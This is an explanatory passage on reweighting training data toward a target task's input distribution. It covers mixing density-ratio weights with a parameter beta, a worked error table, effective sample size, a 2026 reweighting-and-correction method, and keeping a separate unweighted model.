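Here $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and every training example has a weight of at least $1-\beta$. Flattening the weights doesn't guarantee this minimum, because an input that never occurs in the task has a density ratio of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

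Suppose 90% of the task's inputs and 10% of the training inputs come from region B. The table shows the squared error for three values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Prediction | Error on the task | Error on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 73 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

The best $\beta$ depends on how likely the task is to change. If there is an 80% chance that the task stays as it is and a 20% chance that its inputs go back to the training distribution, $\beta=0.8$ minimises the expected error, giving 19.2 compared with 21.8 for full weighting. Mixing also makes the weights more even, which increases the effective sample size. With 100 training examples, it is 12 for full weighting and 36 for $\beta=0.5$.

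*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the training data to match important statistics of the task's inputs while keeping the weighted distribution close to the original. It then keeps the existing model and adds a correction trained on the weighted data. The paper proves that the corrected model is better on the task if the improvement on the weighted data exceeds a threshold. This guarantee covers only the task, so the developer still has to check the model's accuracy on other inputs.

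A developer with room for two models can keep the unweighted one and use the specialised one only for inputs that resemble its task. This avoids most of the loss if the program can reliably recognise those inputs.
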